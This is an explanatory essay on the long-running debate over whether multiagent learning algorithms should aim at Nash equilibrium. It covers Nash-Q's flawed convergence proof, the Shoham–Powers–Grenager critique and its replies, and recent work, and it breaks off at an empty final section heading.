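# Should Multiagent Learning Aim at Nash Equilibrium?

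## What is a Nash equilibrium, and what would it mean to learn one?

Researchers in multiagent learning, a field between artificial intelligence and game theory, study agents that adjust their behaviour from experience when the result of an action also depends on what other agents do. Those other agents may be learning too. Examples include bidding programs in an auction and two poker programs that play each other many thousands of times. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each agent, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. For decades, researchers mostly judged a learning rule by whether agents that use it settle into a Nash equilibrium.

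One can also judge a learner by the payoffs it earns against the opponents it meets, and the same rule can do well by one standard and badly by the other. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006), in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, observed that most published results concerned the play learners converge to rather than their payoffs, and asked which was the right focus. The dispute is hard to follow without definitions, partly because "learning a Nash equilibrium" has several meanings.

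### Strategies and best responses

A game consists of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. In the Prisoner's Dilemma two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D). Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, gives the game these payoffs, with the row player's number first:

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
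| **C** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **D** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Players may also randomise by using a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over their actions. They value a mixed strategy by its expected payoff, found by multiplying the payoff at each combination of actions by the probability of that combination and adding the results. Suppose the row player cooperates with probability 0.5 and the column player with probability 0.25. The combinations (C, C), (C, D), (D, C) and (D, D) then have probabilities 0.125, 0.375, 0.125 and 0.375. The row player's expected payoff is 0.125 × 3 + 0.375 × 0 + 0.125 × 5 + 0.375 × 1 = 1.375, and the column player's is 2.625.

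A best response is a strategy that earns the highest expected payoff against the other players' given strategies. Since a mixed strategy earns a weighted average of what its actions earn, some single action always does at least as well as any mixture. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, D is the best response whatever the other player does, because it earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector.

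### Nash's condition

Write sᵢ for player i's strategy, s₋ᵢ for everyone else's, and uᵢ for player i's expected payoff. A profile s* is a Nash equilibrium if, for every player i and every alternative strategy sᵢ,

uᵢ(s*ᵢ, s*₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(sᵢ, s*₋ᵢ).

Each strategy in the profile is thus a best response to the rest. John Nash called such a profile an equilibrium point, and in *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951) he proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one, as long as the players can mix. The proof uses a continuous map that shifts each player's probabilities towards any action that would do better than the player's current strategy. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, this map leaves some profile unchanged, which happens only if no player has a better action to shift towards.

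The condition is strict, and a program that learns from finite data will usually miss it by a little. Hence the approximate version: a profile is an ε-Nash equilibrium if no player can gain more than ε by changing alone, that is, if

uᵢ(s*ᵢ, s*₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(sᵢ, s*₋ᵢ) − ε.

Mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma meets this condition only if ε is at least 2, because a player who switches to defection raises their payoff from 3 to 5.

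Garrido-Merchán warns that a small ε does not guarantee that play is near an exact equilibrium. Suppose (top, left) pays both players 50, (top, right) pays both 0, (bottom, left) pays the row player 1 and the column player 2, and (bottom, right) pays both 1. The only Nash equilibrium is (top, left). Yet (bottom, right) is an ε-equilibrium with ε = 1, because neither player can gain more than 1 by switching alone.

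A game can also have several exact equilibria. In the battle of the sexes two people want to spend the evening together but differ about where:

| | Opera | Football |
|---|---|---|
| **Opera** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Football** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Both players going to the opera is an equilibrium, and so is both going to the football. In a third, mixed equilibrium, each player randomizes so that the other is indifferent between the two actions. If the row player picks Opera with probability p, the column player expects p from Opera and 2(1 − p) from Football, which are equal at p = 2/3. If the column player picks Opera with probability q, the row player expects 2q from Opera and 1 − q from Football, which are equal at q = 1/3. With these probabilities, the players go to different events 5/9 of the time and expect only 2/3 each, less than the 1 each would get at the pure equilibrium they like less.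 Agents that reach a Nash equilibrium in this game can therefore earn very different amounts depending on which one they reach.

### One round or many

Learning takes more than one round, so learners usually play the same game repeatedly. The one-shot game they play each round is the stage game. The repeated game is the whole sequence of rounds treated as a single game, in which a strategy maps past play to the next action. The stage game and the repeated game can have quite different equilibria.

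In the stage game of the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting (D) is each player's best response whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. It gives each player a payoff of 1, while mutual cooperation would give each 3.

Now suppose the game repeats forever and players multiply a payoff t rounds ahead by γ to the power t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. A higher γ puts more weight on the future. Suppose also that the other player uses grim trigger: cooperate until the opponent defects, then defect forever. Steady cooperation against this strategy is worth 3/(1 − γ), while defecting at once brings 5 followed by 1 in every later round, for a discounted total of 5 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperation does at least as well when γ is 1/2 or more. For example, cooperation is worth 5.0 and defection 5.67 when γ = 0.4, but 7.5 and 6.5 when γ = 0.6. An experimenter's choice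 of γ therefore determines whether two grim-trigger players are in equilibrium.

Cooperation requires more patience when punishment is milder. Tit-for-tat copies the other player's last action, so it punishes a single defection for only one round. A player can exploit this by alternating D and C, which yields 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. This beats steady cooperation when γ is below 2/3. Cooperation also depends on there being no known last round. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, point out that with a fixed finite horizon the only equilibrium is defection in every round. Defection in the last round cannot be punished later, so both players defect. That removes any reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round.

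The folk theorem generalises the grim-trigger argument. Suppose some mixture of joint actions would give the players certain average payoffs, and each player's average is above the lowest payoff to which the others can hold that player. If the players are patient enough, the infinitely repeated game has a Nash equilibrium with exactly those averages. In the simplest proof, everyone follows an agreed plan, and if one player deviates, the others hold that player to this lowest payoff forever.

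Such a threat may not be credible, since punishing can leave the punishers worse off than forgiving would. Fudenberg and Maskin therefore proved a stronger version in which carrying out each threat is a best response when the time comes to punish. Their version covers every two-player game, and games with more players if the range of possible payoffs meets a certain condition.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma the lowest level is 1, so for patient players the equilibrium payoffs include 3 each, but also 4.3 for one player and 1.01 for the other. Garrido-Merchán concludes that we learn almost nothing from a report that agents reached an equilibrium of this repeated game. That seems right, and it is a problem for the convergence standard, which excludes cooperation if it requires an equilibrium of the stage game but excludes very little if it accepts any equilibrium of the repeated game.

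Much of the literature nevertheless aims at stage-game equilibrium, where stationary policies matter. A stationary policy draws each action from the same distribution, whatever happened before. A player using one cannot reward or punish the other player's past actions, so two stationary policies in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma are best responses to each other only if both always defect.

### Why two-player zero-sum games are different

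In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. In matching pennies, the usual example, each player shows heads or tails, and the row player wins 1 from the column player if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. A player's security level, or maximin value, is the highest expected payoff they can guarantee against any opponent. In matching pennies it is 0, and a player secures it by showing heads with probability 1/2.

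John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 links the two players' guarantees. In any finite two-player zero-sum game,

max over s₁ of min over s₂ of u₁(s₁, s₂) = min over s₂ of max over s₁ of u₁(s₁, s₂).

The left side is the highest payoff player 1 can guarantee, and the right side is the lowest payoff to which player 2 can hold player 1. Because the two are equal, a player would lose nothing by having to announce a mixed strategy in advance. This common number is the value of the game.

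It follows that every equilibrium yields the value, so it does not matter which one the players reach. An equilibrium strategy also guarantees its user at least the value, whatever the opponent plays. Equilibrium strategies are interchangeable, so if player 1 takes a strategy from one equilibrium and player 2 takes one from another, the pair is still an equilibrium. An agent can therefore work out its half of an equilibrium alone and use it against a stranger. However, the guaranteed amount may be much less than the agent could have gotten. Against an opponent who always shows heads, the half-and-half strategy gets an average of 0 per round, while a row player who noticed the habit would get 1.

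Outside this class, players can't always combine strategies from different equilibria safely. Nash gave an example in which two players earn 1 each if their actions match and lose 10 each if they do not. Both ways of matching are equilibria, but if each player picks a strategy from a different one, both lose 10. The battle of the sexes shows that equilibrium payoffs can differ and that an equilibrium strategy may not guarantee its equilibrium payoff. The row player's strategy in the mixed equilibrium, Opera with probability 2/3, earns only 1/3 if the other player chooses Football. Playing Opera with probability 1/3 guarantees 2/3 whatever the other player does. Every finite game still has an equilibrium, and it pays each player at least their security level, since they could otherwise do better by switching to the strategy that guarantees that level. But a player can count on the equilibrium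 payoff only if the others play their equilibrium strategies too.

### What counts as learning one

Nash's condition does not describe how players would reach an equilibrium. According to Garrido-Merchán, game theorists treat an equilibrium as a consistency condition on a set of strategies, while reinforcement learning researchers treat it as a target for an algorithm to reach. Researchers who take the second view have to state who is playing and what is supposed to converge.

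Most results concern self-play, in which every player uses the same learning rule. Shoham and colleagues asked whether researchers chose this setting for technical convenience. A result proved for self-play may not hold when players use different learning rules.

Regret gives a standard that does not depend on who the opponent is. After T rounds, a player's regret is

Regretᵢ(T) = max over actions a of Σₜ [uᵢ(a, a₋ᵢ(t)) − uᵢ(a(t))],

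where a(t) is the combination of actions in round t and a₋ᵢ(t) is the others' part of it. It measures how much more the player would have earned by always playing the best single action in hindsight. A no-regret rule drives the average per round to zero or below against any opponent, and so in the long run earns at least the security level.

The comparison holds the other players' past actions fixed, although in repeated play they might have responded differently. Suppose two tit-for-tat players cooperate for ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma and earn 30 each. Against those ten cooperative moves, constant defection would have earned 50, so each player has a regret of 20. But tit-for-tat would have retaliated, so constant defection would actually have earned 5 once and then 1 nine times, a total of 14. As Shoham and colleagues remark, a no-regret standard requires defection in the repeated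 Prisoner's Dilemma and so rules out cooperation between tit-for-tat players.

Different things can converge when players learn. In the most demanding sense, their current strategies do, meaning that the probabilities each player would use in the next round approach an equilibrium and stay there. In a weaker sense, time-averaged play (the share of past rounds in which each player chose each action) converges. A third possibility is that only the payoffs converge, with each player's average earnings approaching a level such as the value of a zero-sum game.

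Even in a tiny game, players' average behavior can be close to a Nash equilibrium while their play in each round is not. In fictitious play, one of the oldest learning rules, each player counts the opponent's past actions and plays a best response to the observed frequencies. Garrido-Merchán ran it on matching pennies for 20,000 rounds, and each player's share of heads was 0.5025, very near the equilibrium value of one half. But the rule determined which side each player showed in every round, so an opponent who knew the rule could have won every time.

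The same monograph reports a run of multiplicative weights on rock-paper-scissors. This no-regret rule gives exponentially more probability to actions with higher past payoffs. Over 2,000 steps, the current strategies' distance from equilibrium rose from 0.036 to 1.202 on a standard measure (the summed Kullback–Leibler divergence), while payoffs stayed at zero. Someone watching only the payoffs would not have noticed that the final strategies were worse to deploy than the initial ones.

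In a zero-sum game one can at least use the averaged strategy instead of the latest one. In other games the average can be misleading. Vidal's *Learning in Multiagent Systems* describes two players using fictitious play in a game where they do well only by choosing different actions, A and B. Both start out believing that the other leans towards B, so both play A. Both then expect A, so both play B, and they keep switching together forever. Each player's frequencies approach one half, which is the game's mixed equilibrium, yet both receive the worst available payoff in every round. If they had each tossed a separate coin, their choices would have differed half the time. The separate averages don't show how the players' choices line up, which looser concepts such as correlated equilibrium take into account.

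## Why did multiagent learning aim at Nash equilibrium, and who objected?

Game theorists and AI researchers brought equilibrium into multiagent learning for different reasons. Game theorists have studied learning rules since 1951, when George Brown proposed fictitious play as a way to compute equilibria. In the 1990s, AI researchers wanted to extend a successful learning method from one agent to several, and its formula required a number that a Nash equilibrium could provide.

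### From Q-learning to Nash-Q

The single-agent method is Q-learning. An agent moves between states, and for each state s and action a it keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the discounted reward it will collect by taking a in s and acting well from then on. When it receives a reward r and arrives in a new state s′, it updates the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γV(s′)].

Here α is the learning rate, γ is the discount factor, and V(s′) is the value of the new state, which the agent takes to be the largest Q in that state. The estimates converge to the correct values if the environment does not change, the agent keeps trying every action, and α shrinks at a suitable rate.

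With several agents, the setting becomes a stochastic game. Each state is a stage game, and the players' joint action determines both their rewards and the chances of moving to each other state. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2003), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a blunter early version of their later critique, point out two problems with using Q-learning here. The first is easy to fix. An action's value depends on what the others do, so the table has to list joint actions. The harder problem is computing V, because the largest entry in the new table may require the cooperation of a player the agent does not control.

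Michael Littman's minimax-Q (1994) solved this for two-player zero-sum games by using the security level instead:

V₁(s) ← max over p of min over a₂ of Σ p(a₁) Q₁(s, a₁, a₂),

where p is a mixed strategy for player 1 and the sum runs over player 1's actions. Say player 1's entries for some state are 3 and 0 in the top row and 1 and 2 in the bottom row. The largest entry is 3, but player 1 can guarantee only 1.5, by choosing the top row a quarter of the time. Littman and Csaba Szepesvári proved in 1996 that minimax-Q converges to the correct values in every zero-sum stochastic game, so two agents that use it reach an equilibrium.

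Outside zero-sum games there is no reason to expect the other player to do as much damage as possible. Junling Hu and Michael Wellman's Nash-Q (1998) therefore replaced the security level with an equilibrium payoff:

Vᵢ(s) ← Nashᵢ(Q₁(s), …, Qₙ(s)).

At each step the agent treats everyone's current estimates for the state as a stage game, solves that game for a Nash equilibrium, and uses player i's payoff at that equilibrium. It needs a table of estimates for every player, so it must see every player's rewards. It also needs to know which equilibrium to use. If the stage game is a battle of the sexes, the row player's Nash payoff is 2, 1 or 2/3, depending on the equilibrium, and two learners that choose different equilibria are each planning for joint play that won't happen.

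Nash equilibrium was now a component of the algorithm, and convergence to it was the test of whether the algorithm worked.

### The flaw in the proof

Hu and Wellman proved that Nash-Q converges if every stage game encountered during learning, and the one formed by the correct values, has one of two kinds of equilibrium. In the first, every player gets their highest possible payoff. In the second, a player who keeps to the equilibrium does at least as well when the other player departs from it. The proof relies on a lemma that each update is a contraction, which means it reduces the largest error in the tables to at most γ times its previous size.

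Bowling (2000), in *Convergence Problems of General-Sum Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, found that the lemma is false. The proof had skipped the case in which the correct values have an equilibrium of the second kind and the current estimates have one of the first. The counterexample is small enough to work through with numbers. Take a state with these correct payoffs:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
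| **Top** | 1, 1 | 0.8, 1.1 |
| **Bottom** | 1.1, 0.8 | 0.9, 0.9 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and its only equilibrium (bottom, right) pays 0.9 each. Now let the learner's estimates be slightly wrong:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1.1, 1.1 | 0.9, 1 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 0.9 | 0.8, 0.8 |

Every entry is off by 0.1, but the equilibrium has moved to (top, left), where each player gets 1.1. If an earlier state always leads to this one and gives no reward itself, its correct value with γ = 0.9 is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, but the update sets it to 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99. The error is now 0.18, larger than any error in the tables before the update.

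This example refutes the lemma but doesn't show that Nash-Q fails, because a second round of updates would correct the mistake. The mistake has a more general cause. As Bowling explained, a small change in the estimates can cause a large change in a state's equilibrium value. Minimax-Q avoids this problem because the value of a two-player zero-sum game never changes by more than the largest change in the payoffs.

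Bowling repaired the lemma by requiring all the stage games to have equilibria of the same kind throughout learning. This condition is hard to use because the estimates change with every update, and nothing ensures that the games they define keep the same kind of equilibrium. The games defined by the correct values must also have that kind of equilibrium, and the learner does not yet know those values. Littman's Friend-or-Foe algorithm (2001) made the restriction explicit by splitting the method into two versions. One assumes that some joint action is best for all the players, and the other uses the minimax update. Shoham and colleagues concluded that Nash-Q was meant to handle general games, but that its guarantees ended up covering cases much like the ones researchers could already handle, namely zero-sum games and games in which all players receive the same payoff.

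### Two criteria, and an algorithm that meets them

Bowling and Manuela Veloso next wrote down what a learning algorithm should achieve. According to Powers and Shoham, in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, they were the first in AI to state formal requirements for multiagent learning. They had two:

- **Rationality:** if the other players' policies converge to stationary ones, the learner converges to a stationary policy that is a best response to them in the stage game.
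- **Convergence:** the learner always converges to a stationary policy.

In self-play, the two criteria together imply Nash equilibrium, though neither mentions it. The second ensures that every player ends up with a stationary policy, and the first ensures that each of those policies is a best response to the others, which is Nash's condition. The restriction to self-play matters because no learner can be guaranteed both to settle on a stationary policy against every possible opponent and to best-respond to the stationary ones.

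Bowling and Veloso's own algorithm, WoLF-IGA ("win or learn fast"), changes its strategy slowly when it is doing well and quickly when it is doing badly. Their proof covers two players with two actions each, who can see each other's mixed strategies and adjust their own in infinitely small steps. Conitzer and Sandholm's *AWESOME* (2006) removed all of these restrictions. The name stands for "Adapt When Everybody is Stationary, Otherwise Move to Equilibrium", which describes the method fairly well.

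An AWESOME agent first computes a Nash equilibrium of the stage game and plays its part in it. It divides the game into epochs, and after each one it compares every player's action frequencies, including its own, with the equilibrium probabilities. If the difference is too big, it stops assuming that everyone is playing the equilibrium, picks an action at random and repeats it. From then on it switches only if another action would have done significantly better against the others' play in the last epoch. It also compares each player's behaviour in consecutive epochs. If someone seems to be changing strategy, the agent discards everything it has learned and goes back to its equilibrium strategy.

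If the epochs had a fixed length, random fluctuations would eventually trigger a restart. The agent therefore lengthens its epochs and tightens its tolerances on a schedule that gives it a positive chance of never restarting again. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that, with this schedule, AWESOME meets both requirements for any finite number of players and actions. It needs to observe only the actions the other players take.

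The result involves less learning than it seems to. The agents have to know the game's payoffs, and every copy has to compute the same equilibrium before play begins. In the self-play experiments, on rock-paper-scissors and on a three-action game in which fictitious play cycles forever, the agents never gave up the equilibrium hypothesis, so they kept playing the strategies they had started with. AWESOME did learn the best response to a stationary opponent that chose its first action 40% of the time and its second 60%, but fictitious play learned it sooner.

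### The case for the target

Nash equilibrium is an attractive outcome for learners because if they settle anywhere else, at least one of them could get a higher payoff by changing its strategy. A learner that never takes such a gain has a basic flaw. Self-play also provides a clear test, because researchers don't have to decide which opponents are realistic, and anyone who knows the payoffs can calculate how much each player would gain by deviating.

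Conitzer and Sandholm gave the fullest defence of aiming specifically at an equilibrium of the stage game. They called convergence to one in self-play a minimal requirement, which a good algorithm might well exceed. They granted that equilibria of the repeated game can give higher payoffs, but argued that whether a pair of strategies is such an equilibrium depends on how much the players value the future. A player who cares only about the present round is in effect playing the stage game, so an algorithm that has to work for any discount factor must be able to reach a stage-game equilibrium.

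That argument is sound, but it shows only that a learner should reach a stage-game equilibrium when the players are extremely impatient. It does not extend to patient learners, and a designer who knows the discount factor can give it to the algorithm as an input.

They also argue that repeated play may be only a training device. Someone who trains a soccer program by having it play thousands of games may care only about how it plays in the next real match. Cooperation that depends on threats about later training games would then be an artefact of the training. This seems to me the stronger argument, since much AI training works this way.

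They also considered correlated equilibrium, which is easier to compute and can give players higher payoffs. It relies on signals that the players can observe and base their actions on. Without such signals, only the Nash equilibria are available, so again a robust learner needs to be able to reach one.

### What Shoham, Powers and Grenager objected to

In 2007 the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published the critique by Shoham and colleagues in a special issue, with replies from other researchers. Their main conclusion was that it is "not well motivated" to define arbitrary learning strategies and then analyse whether they converge to an equilibrium of the stage game. They also questioned the emphasis on self-play and on how agents play rather than the payoffs they receive, and asked why so many results covered only two agents.

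The 2003 draft had been harsher, and called the focus on Nash equilibrium misguided. A security-level strategy specifies what a player should do, but Nash's condition only identifies a point at which learning can stop, not how to reach it. If there are several equilibria, the players need outside help to agree on one, and with that help it is unclear why they would need learning to coordinate. The draft also asked why an equilibrium of the current stage game should matter to agents playing a much longer game.

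Behind all this they saw a failure to say which problem a piece of research was meant to solve. They distinguished five agendas:

| Agenda | Question | Role of equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| **Computational** | How can a learning rule compute properties of a game? | Often the thing to compute |
| **Descriptive** | How do people, animals or organisations learn among other learners? | A possible outcome, if the learning model fits real behaviour |
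| **Normative** | Which learning rules are in equilibrium with each other? | Central, but in the repeated game |
| **Prescriptive, cooperative** | How should a designer program agents that share a payoff? | Rarely any, since the agents cannot deviate from their program |
| **Prescriptive, non-cooperative** | How should an agent learn so as to earn a high reward against a given class of opponents? | Not a goal in itself |

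Fictitious play began as part of the computational agenda. Such methods are seldom the fastest way to find an equilibrium, but they are easy to understand and program. A convergence proof is of little use to the descriptive agenda without a reason to believe that real agents learn the way the proof assumes. Shoham and colleagues thought game theorists sometimes gave this justification too little attention because they wanted a process that would support their central concept.

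The normative agenda treats whole learning rules as strategies. One might ask, for example, whether fictitious play and Q-learning are best responses to each other in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Shoham and colleagues considered this agenda legitimate but knew of only one example of it, by Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz.

The 2003 draft listed four agendas, leaving out the computational one, and picked the non-cooperative prescriptive agenda as the right one for AI. Minimax-Q fits that agenda in the special case of zero-sum games, but according to the draft, Nash-Q fits none of the four.

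Their practical example was the Trading Agent Competition, in which programs trade in several linked markets. Most of the programs tried to predict prices, and the draft reported that none computed a Nash equilibrium. Perhaps the teams would approach an equilibrium after years of improving their programs, but that would not help a team win next year's competition. By the time of the special issue, they knew of one entrant that had made good use of approximate equilibria, and they cited poker as another success. They accepted that equilibria become more informative as the stage game gets simpler and the players repeat it for longer, but they opposed adopting equilibrium by default in complex games.

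### Better payoffs away from the stage-game equilibrium

Powers and Shoham made the complaint about payoffs more specific. An agent can satisfy both of Bowling and Veloso's criteria, which concern how it plays, and still earn very little.

In their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Two tit-for-tat players get 3 each per round. Two learners that meet the criteria in self-play must end up at the stage game's only equilibrium, mutual defection, where they get 1 each.

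The other example is Chicken:

| | Dare | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| **Dare** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **Yield** | 1, 4 | 2, 2 |

If both players use the same stationary policy and dare with probability p, each expects 2 + p − 3p² per round. In the symmetric equilibrium, p is 2/3. Daring then earns 4 × 1/3 and yielding earns 1 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3, so both actions earn 4/3, or about 1.33. If both players dared with probability 1/6 instead, each would earn about 2.08, the most that any shared stationary policy can achieve. That policy is not an equilibrium, because a player who always dared against it would earn about 3.33. The players can do better still by taking turns, with one daring while the other yields. Each then earns 4 and 1 in alternate rounds, an average of 2.5.

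This example counts against stage-game equilibrium as a target, but not against repeated-game equilibrium. Mutual tit-for-tat is a Nash equilibrium of this repeated Prisoner's Dilemma when γ is at least 1/3, because a player facing tit-for-tat then does no better by defecting permanently, or by alternating between defection and cooperation, than by cooperating steadily.

In Chicken, when one player dares and the other yields, neither can gain by switching, because the darer would get 2 instead of 4 and the yielder would get 0 instead of 1. Players who take turns daring are therefore in a stage-game equilibrium in every round, and once they have settled who goes first, they need neither threats nor patience to continue. They break only the rule that requires a stationary policy. They could satisfy that rule by always letting the same player dare, for the same total of 5, but then one player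 would get 4 in every round and the other 1.

A defender of Nash equilibrium can therefore accept both examples and aim for an equilibrium of the repeated game instead. But the folk theorem applies here too, so patient players of Chicken have equilibria in which each player gets 2.5 and others in which each gets 1.01. A researcher who cares about high payoffs has to make them a separate requirement, so Powers and Shoham wrote their criteria in terms of payoff.

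### The replies

Stone (2007), in *Multiagent learning is not the answer. It is the question*, thought the critics had conceded too much to game theory. He read at least four of their five agendas as still describing learning in game-theoretic terms. Stone worked on simulated robot soccer, where each player has 10 teammates and 11 opponents and makes decisions ten times a second on incomplete information. In principle, one can write this down as a game, but the methods of the time offered little hope of identifying an equilibrium, and writing it down that way would not have helped anyone build a better team. His players learned particular skills, such as when and where to pass, without explicitly modeling what their opponents would do.

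This weakens Conitzer and Sandholm's soccer example. They were right that a team in training has no use for threats about later practice games, but that doesn't mean anyone can compute the equilibrium the team is supposed to reach. But Stone's point depends on scale and the state of the art, and he presented it that way. He did not argue that equilibrium would be the wrong target for a soccer team that could find one.

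Fudenberg and Levine (2007), in *An economist's perspective on multi-agent learning*, replied that for economists the main purpose of a theory of learning is to predict behaviour. They wanted to know when play in a game will look like an equilibrium. From this point of view, the normative agenda begs the question, because it assumes that the learning rules start out in equilibrium with each other, and there is no reason to think they would.

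They also asked whether the same agents play each other every round. If two agents do, each may try to influence what the other does later, and the natural benchmark is an equilibrium of the repeated game. If instead 1,001 players are matched at random each round, the chance of meeting the same opponent next time is one in a thousand, so rewarding or punishing that opponent is almost pointless. Each player does approximately best by maximising the current round's payoff, unless the players are so patient that even remote consequences matter. The stage game is then the right game to study, and whether it is in equilibrium depends on how the whole population plays. We can learn little about that from an individual who does well with an unusual strategy, as the winners of rock-paper-scissors tournaments do.

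I find this the most useful of the replies because it supports the stage-game target for large anonymous markets but not for the two-player repeated games in which most of the algorithms above were tested. Fudenberg and Levine also agreed that there had been a "rush to equilibrium" and that convergence should not be the main reason for interest in a learning rule.

Sandholm, who also wrote for the special issue, had already made his case for convergence with Conitzer. A different defence came from Tuyls and Parsons (2007), in *What evolutionary game theory tells us about multiagent learning*. Evolutionary game theory studies populations in which successful strategies spread. Its standard model, the replicator dynamics, has the share xₐ of players who use strategy a change at the rate

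dxₐ/dt = xₐ (uₐ − ū),

where uₐ is the strategy's payoff against the present population and ū is the population's average payoff.

In Powers and Shoham's Prisoner's Dilemma, if a share x of the population cooperates, cooperators earn 3x and defectors earn 4x + (1 − x) = 3x + 1. Defectors always earn 1 more, so their share grows until nobody cooperates. A population made up entirely of cooperators would also stay as it is, but only until a few defectors appeared. Tuyls and Parsons drew on the general result that every Nash equilibrium is a rest point of these dynamics, and every rest point that withstands small disturbances is a Nash equilibrium. They concluded that Nash equilibria deserve more attention than Shoham and colleagues had given them, since they include all the stable rest points.

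They used the method to compare two designs of auction with many buyers and sellers. Traders could bid by a rule that imitates human behaviour, by a rule written for software, or by bidding what the goods were worth to them. In the model, traders who started out split equally between the human and software rules all ended up using the software rule in one design and the human rule in the other. A designer can estimate how likely each equilibrium is, and what traders will earn on average, by measuring how many starting populations lead to each one. This partly answers the complaint about multiple equilibria, as long as the short list of strategies includes the ones traders would really use.

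Tuyls and Parsons disagreed with the critics about cooperation too. Parents who care only about getting their own children to school may still share the driving, because each of them saves time. Nobody has programmed them to cooperate, and they can stop at any time, so equilibrium analysis helps to predict whether the arrangement will last. Tuyls and Parsons also doubted that research divides neatly into five agendas. But they agreed with the critics' main points, and for agents with limited computing power they ranked individual payoffs above equilibrium analysis. Their stability result describes the points where learning can settle but doesn't guarantee that it will, and in some games whole classes of learning rules never settle.

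### The target in 2026

Some researchers still train agents directly towards Nash equilibrium. In *DNQ*, Xie, Koh and colleagues (2026) revived the idea behind Nash-Q for games in which two to four agents bid against each other over five turns. A neural network estimates the payoffs of the stage game at each state, a separate program finds an equilibrium of that game, and the agents learn to imitate it. The researchers give the traditional reasons for this approach, which are that an equilibrium is stable and that scores in self-play may rise only because the agents have adapted to their training partners.

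The idea has returned with its old difficulties. In the version that models all the agents jointly, the solver looks for equilibria in which nobody randomises and averages them if it finds several. In the battle of the sexes, averaging would have both players toss a fair coin, which is not an equilibrium. The network also learns only the reward for the current turn, 1 for the winner and 0 for everyone else, although the winner pays out of a budget that has to last for the remaining turns. In the solver's one-turn game, bidding the entire budget is never worse than bidding less. This is a clear case of what the 2003 draft warned about, treating an equilibrium of the stage game as good play in a longer game. Xie and colleagues tracked prediction error, training time, spending and policy randomness, none of which measures how close the agents came to an equilibrium of the full game.

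In *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026) list Nash equilibrium as an evaluation criterion alongside others such as fairness. They warn that an equilibrium can be bad for everyone, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and that agents may have several to choose from.

Garrido-Merchán goes further and calls Nash equilibrium "a poor learning target" in games that are not zero-sum. The reasons would have been familiar in 2007: there may be many equilibria, all the players may prefer another outcome, and designers usually want something else, such as high total welfare or robustness. Garrido-Merchán advises researchers to name their target and choose it according to how they will deploy the agents. The target might be the best response to a known population of opponents, or the highest total payoff if the designer controls the rewards. Garrido-Merchán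 still recommends equilibrium for two-player zero-sum games.

Garrido-Merchán also writes that the critique by Shoham and colleagues "remains unanswered", which is too strong, because the replies identified settings where stage-game equilibrium is sensible to study, notably large populations. But Fudenberg and Levine, and Tuyls and Parsons, agreed from the start with the critics' narrower charge that convergence to such an equilibrium is not a reason to favor an arbitrarily chosen learning rule.

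## Does rationality require playing a Nash equilibrium?

Perfectly rational players may not play a Nash equilibrium even if they are all sure of each other's rationality, according to Fudenberg and Levine. They pointed to a long literature in which common knowledge of rationality fails to produce an equilibrium. (Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.) Critics of Nash equilibrium often say that it assumes full rationality, which no person or program has. Shoham and colleagues wrote in this spirit when they described bounded rationality as a departure from the "ideal behavior of omniscient agents", and Fudenberg and Levine objected that most game theorists do not identify equilibrium with omniscience.

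### The two interpretations in Nash's thesis

In his 1950 Princeton doctoral thesis, Nash gave two reasons to expect equilibrium play. Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues (1994) note in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* that both appear in the last pages of the thesis and that Nash published neither elsewhere.

The "mass action" interpretation of Nash equilibrium assumes a large population for each role in the game, whose members meet at random to play. They need not know the whole game or reason in complicated ways, as long as they notice which actions give high payoffs. If the share of people choosing each action settles down, and people have come to use only the actions with the highest payoffs against those shares, then the shares form a Nash equilibrium, even if no individual ever randomises.

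Jörgen Weibull, who spoke at the 1994 Nobel seminar that Kuhn chaired, worked out some conditions under which this reasoning holds. Suppose that whenever some actions have above-average payoffs, people drift towards at least one of them, even if nobody is using it yet. Then the share of people using each action can stay constant only at a Nash equilibrium. Imitation does not guarantee this, because people cannot copy an action that nobody uses, such as defection in a population of cooperators. But if every action is in use at the start, imitation favours actions with above-average payoffs, and the shares converge, then they converge to a Nash equilibrium.

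Nash's "rationalistic" interpretation concerns a single play of the game by rational people who know its full structure. Nash assumed that a rational prediction of their behaviour would be unique, that the players could deduce it, and that knowing it would not lead any of them to act against it. Only a Nash equilibrium can meet these conditions. A prediction that both players will cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma fails because each player, expecting the other to cooperate, would defect.

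Bonanno (1991), in *The Logic of Rational Play in Games of Perfect Information*, described it as a basic tenet of the field that if a rational solution exists, it must be a Nash equilibrium. Nash's reasoning supports this conditional claim but gives no reason to believe that every game has a unique rational solution. Eric van Damme, another speaker at the seminar, listed uniqueness among the argument's assumptions.

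### What rationality alone rules out

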